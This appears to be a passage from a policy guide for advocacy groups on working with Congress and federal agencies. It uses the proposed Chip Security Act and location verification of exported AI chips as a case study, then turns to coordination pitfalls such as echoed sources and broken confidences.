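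Letters are quicker, and a member of the minority can send one. Through a Freedom of Information Act request, the political scientist Melinda Ritchie obtained records of more than 100,000 contacts between members of Congress and ten cabinet departments under Presidents George W. Bush and Obama. ScienceBlog's *What U.S. legislators do when they can’t pass laws* reports that members used such contacts to ask for specific policy changes, often ones they couldn't have got through Congress. Because these records can be requested, a group that drafts a letter for a member should expect it to become public.

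Hearings are useful for getting people on the record. In 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said, "There's no evidence of any AI chip diversion." On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." Mollman and Feldman (2026) also report in *Jensen Huang hearing* that the committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he doesn't appear voluntarily on 17 December.

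The White House clears an official's written statement before the official testifies. It also clears written answers sent after the hearing if they give views on legislation. Members therefore do best to ask their most important question aloud, with a follow-up ready.

### Checking where exported AI chips are

Researchers, members of Congress and officials have all worked on a proposal to verify the location of exported AI chips. Congress may be about to pass it, and there are enough public documents to tell which steps led to later ones and which only came before them.

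The proposal is a response to smuggling. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes how shell companies import chips legally into a country such as Malaysia, relabel them, ship them to China and then disappear. The Bureau of Industry and Security has too few people to follow them.

The 2024 IAPS paper *Location Verification for AI Chips* compared ways to check a chip's location. Satellite positioning is precise, but somebody can fake a GPS signal with about $200 of equipment. IAPS preferred to measure delays. A server in a known place sends the chip a message and times the reply, and the chip proves its identity with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server in Kuala Lumpur gets a reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a message, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. That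 rules out mainland China but doesn't identify the building. IAPS thought such a system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

#### From a request for comment to the defence bill

The Commerce Department showed interest in controls built into chips before the think tanks did. CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (January 2024) cites the department's October 2023 request for comment as a sign of the government's interest, which is a documented case of information passing from an agency to a think tank. The report proposed a security module that would stop a chip working without a valid licence, a stronger control than location checks. It called for an executive order from the White House and technical standards from NIST, but not for a law from Congress.

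Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that eight House members from both parties introduced their version on 15 May. According to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, the Senate text would have given exporters 180 days to fit their chips with location checks. The House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), a draft dated 15 July, instead directed the Commerce Department to issue standards.

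Later that month the White House published its AI Action Plan, telling the government to "explore leveraging new and existing location verification features". In August a senior official confirmed that the government was looking into it, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025).

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. A week earlier, prosecutors had charged a co-founder of the server company Super Micro with diverting Nvidia processors to Chinese buyers, which gave the bill new urgency, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). By July, Senate leaders planned to add it and two other bills on chips and China to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA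 ride* (2026), an article posted by Senator Banks's office.

On 3 December, shortly before Huang's hearing, Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott became the last of the leaders to approve including all three bills in the final defence package. Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that Congress still has to pass the package, as it has every year for half a century. The Chip Security Act would direct Commerce to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

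| Earlier step | Later step | Evidence that one led to the other |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce's request for comment, 2023 | CNAS report, January 2024 | Documented: the report cites the request |
| CNAS report | IAPS paper, 2024 | Documented: the paper cites the report |
| Both papers | Chip Security Act, May 2025 | Sequence in time only |
| Chip Security Act | AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Sequence in time only |
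| AI Action Plan | House committee approval, March 2026 | Partly documented: a supporter said the bill advanced the plan |
| Super Micro indictment | House committee approval | A news report says it added urgency |
| Nvidia scandal, November 2026 | Place in the final defence package | Partly documented: a sponsor said it increased support |

There is no direct evidence that the papers influenced the bill, which is the link their funders would care about most. The idea could easily have reached Congress another way. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Google already tracked its own AI chips in its data centres. Representative Bill Foster, who planned the House bill, is a former particle physicist and would have understood signal delays without a think tank's help. A statement from a sponsor or a draft with a researcher's edits would settle the question. Without one, CNAS and IAPS can still take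 credit for working out much of the idea before Congress took it up.

The bill came two months before the Action Plan, so the plan can't have caused it, but the plan did give Republicans a reason to support it. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, said in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that the bill "advances President Trump's AI Action Plan".

Senators had planned to put the bills in the defence package four months before the scandal, so the scandal deserves only some of the credit for their progress. Huang briefly resigned in November after reports of his relationship with an executive of Megaspeed, a Nvidia customer under criminal investigation. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) says his affair and testimony gave the effort new momentum. They may have helped the bills survive the final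 negotiations, where Nvidia and the White House got a similar measure removed last year.

#### What the critics say

Chipmakers argue that the technology isn't ready. The Semiconductor Industry Association's *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026) objects to blanket mandates for "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" mechanisms and warns that rushing them could damage trust in American chips. In a letter, CCIA and other trade associations urged lawmakers to evaluate the technology with NIST and the industry before requiring anything. The request is reasonable, though granting it would have delayed the bill.

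Later developments have undercut the claim that tracking may be infeasible. By December 2025, Nvidia, a member of the Semiconductor Industry Association, had developed a location feature that also measures communication delays, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that on 30 November 2026 the company said it would require some cloud providers abroad to use its tracking tool, which already covers more than 100,000 processors. However, tracking cooperative customers is easier than catching smugglers.

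A determined smuggler might defeat a location check. IAPS warned that a private fibre line could carry replies faster than ordinary internet traffic, which would make a check calibrated to normal delays inaccurate. Somebody who can physically open a chip might also extract its secret key and let another device answer in its place. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* proposes identifying each chip by quirks of its hardware instead, and their method recognised up to 100% of chips in small tests. Even a perfect location check would only show officials where a chip was, not let them switch it off.

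Trust may be the hardest objection to answer, since it depends on what foreign customers believe. China's cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could be back doors, which Nvidia denies. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* argues that Congress should give the Bureau of Industry and Security more money and staff instead of requiring companies to track their chips. The bureau does need more staff, but they would also find more smuggled chips if they had location data.

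Think tanks have kept working on the bill's details as it has advanced. The bill would let companies comply through site inspections, sworn statements or a signal from the chip. In September, CSET found that the signal was the cheapest of the three. Such advice helps the officials who will have to write the rule, regardless of who first proposed the idea.

### Using these routes from outside

Suppose a group wants a law that makes AI companies report serious incidents to CAISSI within 72 hours. It would do better to talk to the people who would receive the reports before writing the bill. The Niskanen Center's *Checklist for Technical Assistance* (2026) gives congressional staff the same advice, because some agency staff prefer to discuss the goal before anyone drafts a bill, and they can suggest a better approach.

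The group could ask who would read a report that arrived on a Saturday, whether the centre could store classified details, and how many reports it could handle in a month. An official can answer these questions without endorsing the bill, which matters because agencies may not use public money to campaign for legislation. If nobody works on Saturdays, the bill needs a longer deadline or funding for a duty officer.

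The next step is to find a sponsor who will formally request technical assistance. The group can help by writing specific questions, since an agency that receives a bill with only a general request for comments may address the wrong things. A request sent on 4 January, the day after the new Congress convenes, might bring an answer between 25 January and early April. A group that hopes to have text ready for the spring should therefore start the informal conversations now.

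The group may never see the agency's answer, but the sponsor's staff can describe the problem without sharing the document. The group can then offer a new paragraph that fixes the problem, perhaps after checking the wording with former agency staff.

#### Taking questions to researchers

Congressional staff ask questions that policy people often can't answer, and it is better for them to admit this than to guess. If a staffer asks whether a smuggler could fake a chip's location, they should write down the exact question and take it to a researcher, because paraphrasing can change its meaning. Whether anyone could fake the location is a different question from whether most smugglers would manage to.

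The reply should be short enough to read aloud at a hearing: "Yes, if they can extract the chip's key. That takes physical access and skill, so the check should still catch many smugglers." If two researchers disagree, it should include both views. It should arrive within a few days, because the staffer will be working on something else by next week.

Researchers also benefit, because a question that three offices ask independently is a good candidate for the next experiment. The group can pass the question to researchers without naming the offices.

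#### Asking each body for compatible things

A group can ask an agency and Congress for different things as long as the requests are consistent. It could ask CAISI to accept voluntary incident reports this winter and ask Congress to make them compulsory later. But it shouldn't tell CAISI that voluntary reporting works well while telling Congress that it has failed.

The group can usually prevent this with a single page that lists its request to each body, the evidence for each request and the compromises it would accept. Everyone who attends meetings should have the current version.

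Lawmakers and their staff can also bring up an organization's past statements. Nvidia lobbied last year against Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act. When Huang told the December hearing that the best chips should go to American companies, which was the point of that bill, Banks reminded him that Huang had called the bill "detrimental" to the United States. Huang said he didn't recall it. A small advocacy group is less likely to be confronted this way on national television, but a staffer who remembers what it said before can do the same in a meeting.

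### How coordination fails

#### One source that looks like three

The debate over chip tracking involves a small circle of experts. CNAS (2024) announced its January report as a collaboration with IAPS. That December, CNAS published a second paper, *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain*. In it, Burga describes himself as an IAPS fellow who wrote the paper with CNAS researchers. Such collaboration is common and legitimate, but a staffer who reads papers from both think tanks might treat their views as independent when they are only partly so.

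The evidence can come from just as few sources. The conservative Heritage Foundation, in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026), and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, both support the bill and mention demonstrations on Nvidia's H100 chips. Transformer also mentions such a demonstration. All three may mean the same one, so they can't be counted as three separate tests of the technology. Support from left and right is still good evidence that a bill can pass.

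People also tend to drop caveats when they repeat numbers. CNAS estimated that smugglers took about 100,000 controlled chips into China in 2024. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* warns that the estimate could range from tens of thousands to a million, depending on the assumptions. *Leveraging Existing Location Verification Technology to Adapt Export Controls*, by the advocacy group ASF and the company GeoComply, later cited CNAS's work on smuggling. GeoComply has a commercial interest in the conclusion because it sells location technology, and the citation adds no new evidence about how many chips were smuggled.

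Before telling an office that several organisations agree, a group should trace each claim to whoever first measured or estimated it. If the claims all come from one paper, the group should name the source and its uncertainty, as in "CNAS estimates, very roughly". This takes about an hour and can keep a member of Congress from repeating a bad number at a hearing.

#### Broken confidences

In November Foster told *MIT Technology Review* that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could of course comply with the Chip Security Act. The industry association was publicly calling the requirements potentially infeasible. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that Foster said the representatives never put anything in writing, and that Nvidia neither confirmed his account nor replied to requests for comment.

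Foster probably did the public a service, since the two positions were hard to reconcile and Congress was about to decide. But he may also have made the next company engineer less willing to give him a straight answer. Losing that candor would hurt a small advocacy group more than it would hurt a member of Congress, because the group has little to offer except trust.

Before leaving a private meeting, a group should ask whether it may repeat what it heard and, separately, whether it may name the source. It should take particular care with technical assistance from agencies. If a Republican staffer mentions that CAISI found a flaw in a bill, and the group repeats this to a Democratic office, it has revealed both the Republican office's plans and the agency's confidential advice. The group can still point out the flaw if it can explain the problem from public information.

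#### Officials who learn they were bypassed

Much useful advice comes through informal calls between congressional and agency staff who know each other. Staff who rely on these calls avoid weeks of waiting but miss a chance to win the rest of the agency's support for the bill. ACUS found that agency staff sometimes give informal help without involving the agency's legislative affairs office or its legislative lawyers, and thought both should know about it.

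A CAISI evaluator might explain a weakness in the government's tests to an outside group, which then tells a senator's aide. If the senator writes to Lutnick about it, the centre's director might first hear of the conversation when the White House calls to ask who has been talking to Congress. The evaluator could lose permission to speak to outsiders, or worse, and everyone else at the centre would notice.

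The group could have avoided this by asking the evaluator whether the point was public and whether the legislative affairs office knew about the conversation. It could also have based the letter on published documents, so that there was no private source to identify.

Sometimes a group has a good reason to bypass an official and take a matter to Congress, for example when an office has ignored a serious warning for months. The group should normally tell the official first. The official may be annoyed but will have time to prepare an answer, and a few offices act once they know a letter from Congress is coming.
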